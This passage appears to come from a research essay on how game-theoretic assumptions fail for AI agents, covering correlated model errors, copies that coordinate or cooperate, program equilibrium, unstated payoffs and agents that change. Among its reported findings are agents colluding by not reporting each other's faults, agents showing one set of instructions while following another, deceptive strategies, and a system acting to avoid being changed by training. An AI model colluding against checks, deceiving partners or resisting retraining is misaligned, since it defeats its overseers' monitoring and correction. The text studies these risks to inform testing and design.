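Better records and the right payoffs would remove most of the faults that Pechon-Elkins and Chun found in their own work. But a carefully fitted model can still mislead if it describes the wrong kind of player. Most behavioural models share four assumptions with ordinary game theory: players choose independently, nobody can read anyone else's strategy, the payoffs in the table are what the players want, and the players stay the same. These are reasonable for strangers in a laboratory, but software agents can break all of them.

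### Copies that fail together

A tester who assumes that agents fail independently multiplies their failure rates to find the chance that they all fail. Suppose ten agents each fail at 5% of tasks. The table compares agents that fail independently with agents that always succeed or fail together.

| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
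| At least one agent fails | 40% | 5% |
| All ten agents fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

A certifier who measured only each agent's own failure rate could not tell these groups apart. The correlated group is safer if the agents handle confidential records and any single leak does harm, but far less safe if all ten check the same payment and a fraud succeeds only when every one of them misses it.

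Even a small correlation between the agents' failures invalidates the calculation. Suppose the ten agents succeed or fail together in a tenth of tasks and independently in the rest. The correlation between any two agents' failures is then only 0.1, but all ten fail in about one task in 200.

Josef Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that measuring the correlation between each pair of agents doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all errors, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they all miss an error an eighth of the time. If instead either exactly one checker or all three miss each error, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three miss it a quarter of the time, even though each pair is still uncorrelated.

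Josef Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

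k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the answer is 2.2. Adding more judges like these could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time.

Upgrading the models may not do much to make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. The most direct fix is to record how often the whole group fails on the same task and use that figure instead of multiplying the models' individual failure rates. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the more basic question of what "independence"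 has to mean for safety methods that rely on independent models.

### Copies that choose alike

The definition of Nash equilibrium has the same weakness, because it depends on what happens when one player changes strategy and the others do not. If two copies of an agent always decide alike, neither can change alone.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how alike copies are. They gave 301 people and 16 models open questions such as "name any city in the world". Some players had no reason to match anyone, some were rewarded for matching another player of the same kind, and others for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

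| Incentive | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to incentives, but they started out so similar that they were better than people at matching and worse at differing. Telling them they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on the results. They did better at differing when the researchers had them list many answers and then pick one at random.

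In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in payoff tables. They told 13 models that the other player ran on the same model. They scored each pair from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the least rewarding symmetric equilibrium. Several open-weight models scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching actions and below −0.5 in games that rewarded different actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly every two-player game. Every model received the same information about its partner, so the scores don't show how much that information helped.

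In the server game, where two buyers need to pick different suppliers, a coordinator can toss a coin and privately send one buyer to North and the other to South. Both firms must trust the coordinator to toss the coin. Neither buyer gains by switching, because both would then pick the same supplier. Each saves $2,000 on average, compared with $750 when they randomise independently. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) proposes such coordinators for choices between agent designs.

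### Cooperating with a copy

Being alike can help players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are copies of the same agent and are certain to make the same choice, they can only earn 2 each or 1 each.

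Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this into a new equilibrium concept. Let b be the chance that the second player makes the same change of strategy as the first. If both are cooperating and the first considers defecting, it expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b,

which is no better than 2 once b reaches one-half. If both are defecting and the first considers cooperating, it expects 2b, which beats 1 once b is above one-half. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium in which both play the same strategy. At b = 0, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

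Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Critics conclude that defecting is still best, because one player's choice is evidence of what its copy will do but does not cause it. Kundu and colleagues leave the question open and offer the concept as a description of how models behave.

Nine models were tested with reported similarity scores between 0% and 100%, with ten trials at each level. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of trials when the score was 80%, and it stopped cooperating at higher scores. The theory therefore describes some models fairly well and others not at all.

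Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated in response to high scores when the prompt attributed the scores to coin tosses or die rolls. A counterpart could probably exploit either model by inventing a score.

Simply telling a model who its partner is has less consistent effects. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this in a 20-round public goods game, where models had 10 points to contribute or keep each round. Some models were told that they faced "another AI agent" and others that they faced themselves, although the latter claim was false in the two-player games. This changed contributions by up to 4 points. Three of the four models generally contributed less when told they faced themselves if the prompt also told them to prioritise the common good, and more if it told them to be selfish. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the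 models who they were playing, most of the differences were below one point and some changed direction. Certifiers should therefore test agents with the same information about their partners that they will have in deployment, including any labels that reveal the partner's model.

### Strategies that other players can read

People can promise to cooperate, but nobody can inspect the reasoning that will produce their choice. A software agent can show another agent its code or instructions. A strategy is then a program that reads the other player's program and chooses an action, rather than the action itself, as in the ordinary game.

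The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain it with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot in the one-shot dilemma above, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, without repetition or outside enforcement.

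When agents can read each other's programs, defecting is no longer the best strategy, because a player who switches programs also changes what the other player does. But two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Because so many outcomes can be equilibria, equilibrium is even less useful for predicting what these agents will do.

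CliqueBot is also fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. Researchers have found two sturdier designs:

- A proof-based program cooperates only if it can prove, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of such a program seem to face a circular problem, but they do cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have verified results of this kind with a computer proof checker.
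- A simulation-based program cooperates outright with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. If both players use it, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, and that choice passes back up the chain. With ε at 5%, the chain has 20 steps on average. A player who always defects instead would earn 3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.10, which is less than 2.

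Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the two designs also cooperate with each other, so two firms would not have to agree on a design in advance. Cooperation among three firms is harder because each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) identifies this endless regress as the reason the basic design works badly with more than two players.

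Reading arbitrary code has proved difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random. Glass instead wrote nine strategies in plain English and had Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and apply them. One player in each pair decided whether to split a sum or keep it all. The strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. In the main version, receiving one share made up for giving away about five, so players gave up little by cooperating, but Glass reports that the result holds for a wide range of payoffs.

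A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy in any wording, but it can also misread one. A bigger difficulty is that a deployed agent could show one set of instructions and follow another, whereas Glass's referee applied every strategy as written. Even genuine instructions only partly determine what a language model does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that could read each other, and some of the strategies that emerged were deceptive.

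Agents usually have only partial information about one another, such as which company made the other's model. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to such cases and ran prisoner's dilemma experiments that gave each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's full code. More transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this dangerous when agents are supposed to check one another, because cooperating then means not reporting each other's faults. The solution is to treat what each agent can see of the others as part of the design. A certifier can record that access and reproduce it in the tests.

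### Payoffs that are not the agent's aims

A behavioural model needs payoffs, and testers usually take them from the prompt. But the points in a prompt may differ from what the agent, its developer or its user pursues. For example, a purchasing agent's prompt might award points for discounts off the list price. The firm using the agent wants to spend less overall, and a bigger discount may not achieve that if the supplier inflates its list prices. The developer may have trained the agent to be considerate to everyone it deals with, including the supplier.

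If the true payoffs are unknown, a fitted model can match an agent's test results and still give a bad forecast. Suppose an agent responds to a partner who has already cooperated. Under the logit formula, its probability of cooperating depends on λ multiplied by the net value it places on cooperating, so a single test cannot separate λ from that value.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, λ | 1 | 4 |
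| Net value of cooperating, in points | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cooperation in the test | 88% | 88% |
| Cooperation if defecting pays 1 point more | 73% | 12% |

Some evidence suggests that models pursue more than their stated payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models were told to maximise their own payoff. It traces their departures from equilibrium to a mechanism inside the model that favours cooperation. However, its prisoner's dilemma prompt also told the models that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium, which the paper acknowledges as a confound. The prompt also described mutual cooperation as "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other result is better for one player without being worse for the other, and this may have encouraged the models to cooperate.

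*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models at ten payoff scales and reports that the scale affected how much they cooperated. Errors also depend on the scale, so this result alone does not show that the models have a hidden aim.

Stated payoffs still affect how models play. In the similarity experiments, Kundu and colleagues found that the models adapted quite predictably when the payoffs changed, and that their written reasoning usually mentioned maximising their own payoff. A tester can therefore estimate an agent's aims by changing one payoff at a time, as in the last row of the table, and should also include outcomes that have no payoff in the prompt.

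Even a good estimate of an AI system's aims may become outdated. AISI points out that training can change these aims in response to what the system does, which most economic models don't allow for. A system that knows this may act to avoid being changed, so its choices during training would partly reflect a payoff that isn't in any prompt.

### Players that change

A certificate for a population assumes that the population stays the same. Suppose three firms each have an independent 20% chance of updating their purchasing agent every month. After six months, the chance that a given agent is unchanged is 0.8^6, or about 26%, and the chance that all three are unchanged is 0.8^18, or about 2%. These updates matter because, as Affonso found, cooperation can change sharply from one version of a model to the next.

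Owners can also copy an agent, which changes the number of players. Suppose ten firms each have one agent in a marketplace that gives a delivery slot to one agent at random, so every firm has a 10% chance. If one firm adds nine copies of its agent, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%, and each rival's falls to 5%. The copied agent behaves as before, so testing its conduct would not reveal the problem.

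New tools change the actions an agent can take, so an equilibrium calculated without them may no longer hold. Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate this with a hypothetical contract negotiation in which two firms each choose an expensive or a cheap model. The second firm may also be able to give its agent a tool for looking up market prices.

| | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
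| Equilibrium without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Equilibrium with the tool available | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

Both firms choose the cheap model in each case. The tool raises the second firm's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the first firm's by 0.72. A certifier who examined only the second firm's agent would see a small improvement.

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose treating the choice of an agent's design as a move in a larger game, and then changing that game. A platform could ban the tool, charge for it or pay firms not to use it. They acknowledge that bans can stifle useful innovation and that firms may find ways around them. A platform also has to know which payoffs the firms care about, so their proposal depends on the previous assumption.

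### Refit, discover or design

AISI's research questions on bounded rationality include the open problem of forecasting how AI systems will behave. AISI lists three current approaches: extrapolating from today's models, calculating Nash equilibria for players with unlimited computing power, and calculating the best strategies for players with limited computing power. It then asks whether behavioural economics, or another field, would lead to meaningfully different predictions.

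A tester could refit the models of human play to each population of agents. These models have few parameters, so they need little data, and a tester can see why they make a given forecast. A small addition to the model would fix some of the failures above. For example, a tester could keep quantal response equilibrium but assume that the agents make one shared choice in some fraction of rounds, and estimate that fraction along with λ. But the tester has to refit the model after every relevant update to the agents, and no value of λ will help if an agent has found an action that the model leaves out.

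Another response is to discover new models from the agents' own behaviour. Automated program search found habits in rock-paper-scissors that a human learning model had missed, and Graber built a mean-field model around the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Kundu and colleagues also developed the similarity equilibrium partly from what models wrote while deciding. A tester can easily collect data by running one agent thousands of times, but those runs are evidence about only one version, and a model fitted closely to its habits may fail on the next. The similarity equilibrium is also limited because some games have no such equilibrium when b lies between 0 and 1.

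The remaining response is to design rules that stay safe under many kinds of behaviour, which reduces the need to predict it. In the server game, each supplier could let one buyer at a time reserve its stock and turn away the next. The two buyers could then not collide, whatever their motives or depth of reasoning, even if they were identical copies. They might still race to reserve North first, so the rule would not make the whole market safe.

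Economists call the general theory robust mechanism design. AISI highlights a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll about a principal who hires an agent without knowing everything the agent can do. Under certain conditions, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the results. Suppose a firm pays a vendor 25% of what the vendor's purchasing agent saves. The firm knows one method that would save $10,000 and cost the vendor $1,000, leaving the vendor with $1,500. The vendor will use a method the firm doesn't know about only if it leaves the vendor with at least $1,500, so that method must save at least $6,000. The firm is therefore sure to keep at least $4,500, whichever method the vendor uses.

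The guarantee fails if some method could do severe harm. Suppose the agent can take a gamble that costs the vendor nothing and has an even chance of saving the firm $20,000 or losing it $100,000. If the vendor shares the savings but not the losses, it expects $2,500 from the gamble and prefers it, while the firm expects to lose $42,500. Carroll's result assumes that no such action exists. AISI does not want to make that assumption about AI, and asks what the best mechanism would be when making harm less likely also makes the model less useful. The firm could cap the size of any single order, for example, which would limit the loss but also rule out some good purchases.
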